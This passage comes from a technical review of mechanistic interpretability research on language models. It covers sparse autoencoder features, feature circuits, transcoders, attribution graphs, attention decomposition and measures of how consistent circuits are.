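Bricken and colleagues had first tried to avoid polysemantic neurons by training models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic, because a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss than a monosemantic one. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for just one input, the model can predict that input's token perfectly but must split its probability evenly among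 three tokens for the rest, so its average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for two of the inputs, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

They therefore left the model unchanged and trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its neuron activations. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they mostly analyzed one with 4,096. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the announcement of the work, lists features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements, among others.

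One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. None of the 512 neurons responded specifically to Arabic script. Among the 20 examples that most activated each neuron, Arabic script appeared only once in total, and the neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

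To see whether such features were typical, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their strongest examples. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A rating above 8 meant that the feature was quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the rater could not even form a hypothesis.

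This is good evidence for premise 3 in a very small model, but features are less clear when they are only weakly active. Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was barely active, compared with 98% at high activation. Bricken and colleagues also doubted that their features were completely monosemantic.

The decomposition was also incomplete. Replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP block's contribution to prediction. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5%, but larger dictionaries also divide features more finely. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and the one with 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third, which at first looked arbitrary, responded to base64 strings that decode to readable text, a property few people would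 have thought to train a probe for.

### Building the circuit

A list of features doesn't explain a behaviour until someone finds out which of them produce it and how they are connected. Marks and colleagues worked this out mainly on Pythia-70M, a model with six layers, using prompts on which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. They trained separate SAEs for the embeddings and for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. They then proceeded as follows:

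1. At every token position, rewrite each activation $x$ as $\sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$. The sum is exactly equal to $x$, so the model's output doesn't change, but every $f_i$ and every $\varepsilon$ is now a separate node.
2. Run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and store the value of every node.
3. Estimate each node's indirect effect on the difference between the two verbs' log-probabilities.
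4. Average the estimates over all the prompt pairs, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value.
5. Estimate the effect that passes along each edge between these nodes, and keep the edges that exceed a second threshold.

The estimate in step 3 uses integrated gradients. For a node $a$ it is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \,\Big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

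with $N = 10$ equally spaced values of $\alpha$. Marks and colleagues found that a single gradient was accurate for most nodes, but gave values that were too small in the first MLP block and the early residual stream.

The single-gradient version makes the relation between features and modules easy to see. The gradient for a feature is the model's gradient along that feature's direction, $\nabla_x m \cdot v_i$. If $\Delta$ stands for the patched value minus the clean value, then

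$$\nabla_x m \cdot \Delta x = \sum_i \Delta f_i \,(\nabla_x m \cdot v_i) + \nabla_x m \cdot \Delta\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the attribution-patching estimate for the whole module, and the right side splits it into one term for each feature and one for the error. A circuit of features records these terms, while a circuit of modules records only their sum. In the French lists, that sum is zero because the terms +2 and −2 cancel.

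For an edge from node $u$ to a later node $d$, the estimated effect is the product of three quantities: the change in $u$, the rate at which $d$ changes with $u$, and the rate at which the metric changes with $d$. If patching lowers $u$ by 2, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises the metric by 1.5, the estimate is −2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = −1.5. For edges between residual-stream features in neighbouring layers, Marks and colleagues subtract the part of the effect that passes through attention and MLP nodes, because those nodes already have their own edges.

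On sentences from a template, they counted a feature at two positions as two nodes, so the circuit specifies where each one acts. On ordinary text, where positions don't correspond across examples, they added up a feature's effects over all positions. Positive and negative effects can cancel in both the sums and the averages, so a feature like B, which helps in some places and hurts in others, can still fall below the threshold.

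### Size, faithfulness and the error terms

Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of Pythia-70M's performance on the verb tasks, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. In Gemma-2-2B, the numbers were about 500 and 50,000. Feature circuits were also more complete. Removing a few of their nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while getting the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

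The comparison favors features in some ways. "Neuron" is used loosely here to mean any coordinate of an activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues later found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that using the neurons inside MLP blocks instead of the blocks' outputs makes circuits about 100 times smaller. The test also covered only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

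The error terms are a more serious problem because an error node in Pythia-70M is a vector with 512 dimensions, so counting it as one node alongside single features makes a circuit look smaller than it is. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and no feature circuit could then reach full performance.

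In the earlier version of the paper, Marks and colleagues put the errors at 1–15% of the variance in the activations, but performance depended on them much more than that suggests. Premise 3 requires the features to add up to nearly all of a module's output. In the residual stream, the features captured nearly all of the variance, but this was not enough to preserve the behaviour.

Marks and colleagues also wanted a circuit small enough to label by hand. They chose prompts such as "The girl that the teacher sees", which should continue with "has" rather than "have", and raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. According to the labels, the circuit has two routes through the model. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and then promote verbs of the matching form. The other starts the same way, but features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause carry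 the subject's number to the end of the clause, just before the verb. The circuit overlapped considerably with the one for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", although the grammar is different.

This 86-node circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the circuit that people read and labelled accounts for about a fifth of the model's behaviour on these sentences. Its two routes are probably real. The score may be lower than expected because the finding that fewer than 100 nodes recover most of the performance is an average over four kinds of sentence, and agreement across a relative clause may need more nodes than the others. The test also ignores some of the 86 nodes, because they are in the embeddings and early layers.

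The method doesn't require anyone to choose a task. Marks and colleagues sorted a large body of text into clusters of similar predictions and built a circuit for each of several thousand clusters. One cluster consisted of sequences such as "Step 1 … Step 2 … Step 3 … Step". Its circuit combined narrow induction features with general succession features. The induction features find the number that followed the same word earlier, and a succession feature can then turn 3 into 4. Marks and colleagues did not score these circuits systematically, and they call evaluating them an open problem.

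### Editing a classifier

A stronger test of the labels is whether they are useful. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) for classifiers that rely on the wrong information. A person inspects every feature in the classifier's circuit and ablates those that should be irrelevant to the task.

The researchers tried the method on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The circuit for the Pythia-70M classifier contained 67 features. The researchers looked at the text that most activated each feature and at the feature's effect on the logits, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

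| Classifier based on Pythia-70M | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using the test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen using the test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
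| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased set | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on gender is the share of cases in which the classifier chose "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman, so the ideal is 50%. Both accuracies come from the same answers, so we can calculate how often the classifier was right for each group. Before SHIFT, it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, and about 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, it was right about 93% and 85% of the time, respectively.

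The neurons did worse even though the researchers chose them with labels that SHIFT doesn't use, apparently because the neurons that matter most for gender are polysemantic and also help to identify the profession. In Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT's edit removed most of the influence of gender but raised accuracy on profession only from 67.7% to 76.0%. Retraining the classifier on the same biased set then raised that accuracy to 95.0% without bringing the bias back.

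SHIFT also offers some support for premise 4. The researchers labelled the features mainly from general text, and the labels correctly predicted the effect of ablating those features on biographies. But the experiment tested 55 features as a group, and it only required most of them to relate to gender. A feature's more specific role could have changed without affecting the result. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals that nobody has identified beforehand. The experiment is weaker evidence for that, since the people who judged the features had also built the training set around gender.

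### What happens to the original neuron

Understanding every feature would still not explain what a particular neuron was doing. In the SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained on neuron activations, the value of neuron $j$ is approximately

$$x_j \approx b_j + \sum_i f_i\, v_{i,j},$$

a sum over every feature with some weight on that neuron. The Arabic feature has a weight of at least 0.1, positive or negative, on 27 of the 512 neurons. If that is typical, the average neuron has weights of this size from 27 × 4,096 / 512 = 216 features. Few of them are active on any one token, so the neuron's value on that token may have a short explanation. Its behaviour in general would be a list of some 200 unrelated items.

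The best reply is that later layers never receive a neuron's value on its own, only the output of the MLP block, which sums the contributions of all the neurons. In a block with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, at least three-quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on that output. Explaining the output therefore explains everything the block contributes to later layers, and the individual neurons are a detail of how the model produces it. On this view, an SAE should decompose what modules write into the stream instead of the neurons' activations. Marks and colleagues did this, as did Ge and colleagues.

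This answers the objection if the aim is to explain a behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what will break if they delete a neuron or a head. The attention SAEs in *Sparse Feature Circuits* decompose the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so a node in the circuit doesn't identify which head produced it.

The reply also leaves out how an MLP block computes its output features from its input features. That computation still runs through the neurons, and a gradient describes it only near the prompts used to measure that gradient. An edge in a feature circuit can therefore depend on context even if the features at both ends keep their meaning. Ge and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks with transcoders for this reason.

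## What feature nodes show that module nodes did not

The IOI task is useful for comparing module nodes with feature nodes because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the attention heads involved in detail and described what their map left unexplained.

### The positional signal in IOI

In sentences of the form "John and Mary … John", the S-inhibition heads pass on where the repeated name first occurred. Part of this positional signal comes from induction heads, although their usual effect at the second "John", predicting "and", does not help here. Wang and colleagues did not determine whether the signal contains a position in the text, the distance between the two occurrences of "John", or something else.

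Kissane and colleagues looked for the answer in the SAE features of layer 5, which contains some of the induction heads. They set one feature at a time to zero and recorded the change in the logit difference between the two names. Three features clearly mattered. Judging by the text that activates them, each responds to a repeated token that had earlier appeared just before or after an "and". This suggested that the signal is which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

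Kissane and colleagues then tested the hypothesis without using the SAE. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from an altered prompt, and measured how much of the logit difference remained. On their scale, 100% is the original logit difference and 0% is the logit difference after setting those outputs to zero.

One altered prompt had different names and extra text, both at the beginning and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. It kept only the side of "and" on which the repeated name first appeared, and 93% of the logit difference survived. Another altered prompt only replaced "and" with "alongside", and just 43% survived.

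The 93% makes it unlikely that the signal is mainly an absolute position or a distance. The 43% counts against a general marker for "first name" or "second name", which changing one word should not affect. But 43% is also too high for the strong form of the hypothesis, that the signal depends on "and" alone. Perhaps "alongside" weakly activates the same features, or the model also has a less specific marker of order.

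Ge and colleagues found similar features and traced how later heads use them, with one prompt for each name order. In "John and Mary … John", "Mary" comes right after "and", which activates features for the second item of a pair. At the second "John", induction features indicate that "and" had followed this name. The name movers then attend to the second item, "Mary". Later heads thus use the apparently useless prediction of "and" to locate the other name, which comes after the "and".

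In "Mary and John … John", "Mary" instead activates features for the first mention of an important person or object, and the name movers attend to tokens with those features. The two mechanisms are asymmetric because the model processes text from left to right, and "and" comes after "Mary".

The same heads perform the task for both name orders, so a circuit of heads looks the same for both. Ge and colleagues say the two feature circuits consist of completely different features, which slightly overstates the difference, since the features for the words "John", "Mary" and "and" play the same part in each. They also call their interpretation of the features non-rigorous. Franco and colleagues later used a different method and found separate signals for the two orders, which makes the distinction more credible.

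### Comparison with supervised features

Finding a few meaningful features doesn't establish that an SAE captures most of what the model uses for a task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this on IOI by building a second dictionary of features from labelled prompts. They labelled each prompt with the correct name (IO), the repeated name (S) and the order of the two (Pos). For each value of a label, such as "Mary" as the correct name, they averaged a head's output over the prompts with that value and subtracted the average over all prompts. This gives a vector $u$ for each value, and the head's output on a prompt $p$ should be close to

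$$a(p) \approx \bar a + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}.$$

The supervised dictionary did well enough to serve as a standard for SAEs. Makelov and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with an SAE's reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task, and removed the reconstructions, keeping only the error terms, to see whether it failed. They also tried to edit the model's representation, for instance from "John" to "Mary", by removing one feature and adding another. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same token as it did when they patched in the activation from a prompt containing "Mary".

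| SAE | Replacing or removing reconstructions | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, trained on IOI prompts | Good | Much worse than the supervised dictionary |
| Newer designs, trained on IOI prompts | – | Competitive with it |
| Standard SAE, trained on web text | Poor | Worst |

The best of the newer designs keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations on each token, set here to three to match the three labels. Makelov and colleagues also checked how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this check, an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could score perfectly by overwriting the whole activation at once.

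These results weaken the argument that features keep their roles across contexts. A feature learned only from IOI prompts has no established meaning on other text, so it has the same limitation as a head studied only on IOI. Only the SAEs trained on general text could overcome this limitation, and they did worst. The result doesn't undermine the "and" features, because Kissane and colleagues had checked that their SAEs for layers 5 and 6 reconstruct the activations well enough on IOI. Researchers still need to make the same check for every other layer and task.

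The supervised dictionary can only find what its labels describe. In the IOI templates, the order of the names and their position relative to "and" always go together, so a researcher could find a direction for the order without suspecting that the direction depends on "and". Researchers got a clue from the SAE features by looking at what activated them in other text.

### Two induction heads with one label

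Features also helped distinguish two heads that shared a label. GPT-2 Small has several induction heads, and researchers had wondered why it needs more than one. SAE features pointed to a difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5. Head 5.1 does long-prefix induction, which needs at least two matching tokens, while head 5.5 needs only one.

Kissane and colleagues tested the heads on random token sequences as well as natural text. They varied the length of the match and measured the average attention each head gave to the token that induction would predict. For head 5.1, average attention rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with longer matches. For head 5.5, it was already about 0.7 with one matching token.

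A researcher who tested these heads only on long repeated sequences would see both doing induction and give them the same label. The heads behave differently only when the match is short, so the shared label would be partly a result of the prompts.

This discovery could have been made without an SAE. Earlier researchers had found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model without using SAEs, and anyone could have varied the match length in GPT-2 Small. The features gave people a reason to test this on these two heads. The refined labels still describe only how the heads do induction, not everything they do.

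### Edge invariance

A circuit also needs edges, and an SAE doesn't supply them. Suppose an earlier feature with direction $v$ affects a later feature through an MLP block, and $w$ is the direction by which the SAE detects the later feature in the block's output. For a small change, the effect per unit of the earlier feature is

$$w^\top W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_1 h + b_1)\big)\,W_1 v.$$

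The factor in the middle depends on $h$, the whole residual stream at that position, so the edge is only a local approximation.

Ge and colleagues avoided this problem with transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes an MLP block's input $x$ and predicts the block's output $y$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D f$$

Training minimises $\lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, so few features are active at a time. The transcoder then takes the place of the MLP block. If feature $i$ of an earlier dictionary $S$ is active, its direct contribution to the input of feature $j$ in a later transcoder $T$ is

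$$f_i^S\,\big(W_E^T W_D^S\big)_{ji}$$

where the superscripts name the dictionaries. The activation $f_i^S$ changes from prompt to prompt, but the matrix entry doesn't. Ge and colleagues call this edge invariance: the weight of the connection between two features is the same on every input. (They treat the scale factor from layer normalisation as a constant.)

The same connection weight between two features can have different effects on different prompts. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the earlier feature's activation is 2, and the later feature's bias is −1.5. The earlier feature contributes 1, which isn't enough to activate the later one. If another feature also contributes 1, the later feature activates at 0.5, and removing either contribution would switch it off. Ge and colleagues therefore expect a strong connection to work again on a new prompt unless other features suppress the later feature.

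Neurons have invariant weights too. The direct connection from one MLP neuron to another in a later layer is the product of a column of $W_2$ and a row of $W_1$, which are both fixed. Transcoders are useful because their sparsity, in Ge and colleagues' view, makes the units at both ends of a connection interpretable. The case for them therefore depends on whether the features have clear and stable meanings.

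Connections between different positions also pass through attention. When a head at position $t$ attends to position $s$ with weight $A_{ts}$, the contribution becomes $f_i\,A_{ts}\,(W_E W_{OV} W_D)_{ji}$. The matrix entry is still constant, but the attention weight depends on the prompt.

Ge and colleagues used such connections to explain how GPT-2 Small keeps track of brackets. A feature in layer 1 is active inside square brackets. In the sequence "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an earlier feature for the opening bracket contributes 104% of its activation at "1", 103% at "2" and 314% at "3". The figure for "3" is so high because a feature for the closing bracket just before it cancels much of the opening bracket's contribution. Both bracket features act mainly through head 1.1, which attends to opening and closing brackets. A circuit with whole heads as nodes would show that head 1.1 matters, but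 not that it carries two signals with opposite effects.

Edge invariance is a property of the transcoder, though, which only approximates the model. Ge and colleagues' transcoders captured 73% to 94% of the variance in the outputs of GPT-2 Small's MLP blocks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that replacing MLP blocks with transcoders changes a model's predictions substantially more than using sparse versions of the blocks' own neurons.

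### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach to larger models at Anthropic, including Claude Haiku 3.5. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. If $f^k$ holds the activations of the features in layer $k$, the predicted output of the MLP block in layer $\ell$ is

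$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_D^{k \to \ell} f^k.$$

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than ordinary transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in layer 1. But this can hide real steps. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features appeared to reinforce each other, and the shorter graph doesn't show this.

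Substituting the features for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.) That isn't accurate enough to explain individual predictions, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement for each prompt they study:

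1. Run the original model and store its attention patterns and normalisation scales. Use these as constants.
2. At each layer and position, add the error term, so that the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. Draw a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output token.
4. For each pair of nodes, compute the edge $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths to the target.
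5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

The result is an attribution graph, in which the edges into a feature add up to its entire input before the activation function. With the usual settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

The graph for "36+59=" in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows the model estimating the size of the sum and computing its last digit in parallel. Some features respond to the approximate size of the numbers and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Others respond to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 and promote sums ending in 5, and the two paths together give 95.

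Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of selected features in the original model. When they reversed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which had roughly the right magnitude but the wrong last digit. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but they warn against reading much into this, because suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

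A circuit of modules could show which layers and heads matter for this sum, but it wouldn't separate the two calculations if they ran through the same MLP blocks. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *DifFRACT* (2026) extend the feature-based method to models that interpret or generate images.

### Why each graph is tied to one prompt

Each claim drawn from an attribution graph rests on a single prompt instead of a distribution of prompts. The attention patterns and error terms come from that prompt, and the graph shows only the features that were active on it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but may diverge elsewhere.

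Inactive features can matter too. Claude Haiku 3.5 has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. This suppression is part of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the graph leaves out the suppressed features by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

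Even the labels in a graph can depend on the prompt. To make graphs readable, people combine related features into groups. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered. A group of features related to Michael Jordan included one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". These choices are reasonable for explaining one prediction, but they again label a unit by what it does in one context.

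Features can also be too narrow to recur across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Two graphs of the same behaviour can therefore contain different features.

Interventions give mixed support for the graphs even on their own prompts. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The same change to the original model and the corrected replacement had effects in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The two models may therefore compute the answer differently even though they match exactly on the prompt itself.

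### Graphs for more than one prompt

Edge invariance offers an obvious way to widen a graph: use the weights and ignore the activations. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a cross-layer transcoder, the direct weight through the residual stream is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_D^{s,\ell},\; W_E^t \Big\rangle$$

where the sum covers the layers to which $s$ writes before $t$ takes its input. No prompt appears in this formula. But millions of features share the same residual stream, so many pairs have large weights by accident even though the two features are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many belonged to features that had no clear connection to games.

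One remedy is to weight each connection by how often the features occur together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution) produced a much more sensible list for the game feature, but it makes the weights depend on a dataset again. It also misses inhibition. If $V_{st} = -5$ and $s$ always switches $t$ off, the two are never active together and the score is zero. An accidental weight of −5 between two features that would never be active together anyway also scores zero, so a score based on co-occurrence can't distinguish effective inhibition from a connection that has no effect.

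Restricting the range of inputs worked better. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both promoted features for numbers ending in 5. The sums also showed the researchers exactly when each feature was active, which exposed labeling mistakes. Based on ordinary text, they had mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5.

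A different approach is to learn one circuit from many examples of a task. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced CircuitLasso, which predicts the features in a later layer from those in an earlier one. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the feature activations in the two layers, with one column for each example, it finds

$$\hat A = \arg\min_A \lVert Z_j - A^\top Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1.$$

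The penalty sets most entries of $A$ to zero, and the others become edges. The method is fast because it needs neither gradients of the language model nor interventions. In a test on 17 small transformers with known circuits, the circuits it found differed from the true ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for attribution patching with integrated gradients. The method took a third of the time. However, the test used the models' own components, so it doesn't measure accuracy on SAE features.

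Yin and colleagues used CircuitLasso to build a circuit of SAE features for how GPT-2 Small represents grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They could follow a feature for words ending in "-self" through five layers. But the circuit also linked a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12, probably because the two often occurred in the same sentences. Regression can't distinguish such a coincidence from a mechanism, and Yin and colleagues warn against treating the edge weights as exact causal effects. They regard their circuits as complementary to attribution graphs. CircuitLasso suggests which connections hold across a task, but interventions are still needed to find out which ones the model uses.

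### The gap left by attention

Freezing the attention patterns leaves out why a head attends where it does. Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that "Sally" in the prompt promotes "Sally" in the output, which explains little. Researchers had already explained this behavior, called induction, in terms of heads. One head marks "Sally" as the token after "Aunt", and another uses this mark to find it. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method might be a step backwards on such prompts.

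The missing part can also be written in terms of features. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the query $q$ and the key $k$. Replacing both streams with sums of SAE features gives

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(q)\, f_j(k)\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Each term in the sum is a QK attribution, the amount that one pair of features adds to the score. Ge and colleagues had used this decomposition on GPT-2 Small in 2024. They found that, in a sentence that repeats "WebM", an induction head attends to the first "M" mainly because a feature for "Web" at the query matches a feature for "the previous token is Web" at the key.

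Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added QK attributions to attribution graphs. They also needed to know which heads carry each edge, which is hard with transcoders. If two features are three layers apart and each layer has 12 heads, a signal can pass through any head or skip the layer, which gives 13³ = 2,197 paths. They therefore used SAEs on the residual stream and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. This makes the heads easy to identify, but the edges through MLP blocks are local approximations again and are no longer invariant.

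In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle feature of "Sally" from the attention calculation of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they also froze the other heads' attention, they got this effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, presumably because other heads could no longer compensate.

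Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers yes-or-no questions about whether a banana is yellow or red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input to these heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish right from wrong answers to a simple sum. The study found no clear evidence for the more expected mechanism, in which the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question.

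This is some evidence that these heads have a general role, checking whether two things fit together. The weights, which don't depend on the prompt, also support this, since the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for the heads that detect a match and negative for the others. But Kamath and colleagues haven't established how many kinds of match the heads can check. They also say that their labels describe what a head does on the prompt they studied, and they generally expect it to do other things elsewhere. QK attributions don't fully explain attention patterns either, because the softmax makes the attention to each token depend on the scores of the others. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because other tokens have low scores.

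### Smaller units of attention

QK attributions still assign the work to whole heads, which can mislead if several heads share a function. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested for this in an 18-layer model. They trained features that move information between positions using a weighted mixture of the heads' attention patterns, and compared them with features limited to one head each. Two to four times as many single-head features had to be active at once to reach the same accuracy, and their attention was harder to interpret. This suggests that functions are often spread over several heads, although Jermyn and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

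He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, went further and replaced the heads themselves. Their method, Lorsa, trains a new attention layer to reproduce the original's output. Each unit in the new layer writes in only one direction, and only the most active units contribute to the output at each position. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in a layer, with 64 active at a time.

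Lorsa has separate units for succession, acronyms and copy suppression, whereas Gould and colleagues had found succession and acronyms in the same head of a larger Pythia model. About a quarter of Lorsa's units drew on several original heads. For example, a unit that does induction only for the word "you" was split almost evenly between two induction heads.

He and colleagues examined the prompt "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B. Three units carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, a second for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more units identify 62 in the same way.

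A language model could interpret the units about as well as SAE features. But the units aren't fully independent. Giving each one its own small QK matrix made the reconstruction much worse, so in Pythia-160M every group of 64 units shares one. The units in a group copy different things but use the same rule for where to attend. Most units were also never active. In early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find units that affect each other's queries or keys, as previous-token heads do for induction heads.

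## Whether features keep one role across contexts

Feature circuits and attribution graphs each explain a single prediction or task. Features are better nodes than modules only if the roles they identify for features also hold on other text. Li and Subramani compared how circuits of modules, neurons and features fare when the examples and the task change.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of a set of science exam questions. The five models belong to the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every unit by attribution and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains the units found in at least half of the example circuits.

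Consistency is how far the same units recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani measure it by reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If three examples have the circuits {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, only a appears in at least half of them, so reuse is ½.

Specificity is how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points by which accuracy on task $A$ falls when one sets every unit in task $B$'s circuit to zero. With six tasks, the specificity gap is

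$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

If ablating the addition circuit costs 60 points on addition, and ablating the other circuits costs 25 points on average, the gap is 35.

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Modules | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
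| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Module circuits are consistent but not very specific, while neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. Mean ablation gave the same pattern as zero ablation.

The modules are consistent partly because the circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit containing a tenth of the model's modules has about 24 modules. Under integrated gradients, 20 to 24 of the modules in a typical example's circuit were MLP blocks, whatever the task. Removing most of the model's MLP blocks would probably ruin almost any ability, so a gap near zero is unsurprising.

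The specificity gap for neurons also depends on the size of the ablation. When Li and Subramani enlarged the example circuits from 10% to 30% of all neurons, the gap fell to 18.1 points under integrated gradients and 14.8 under relevance patching.

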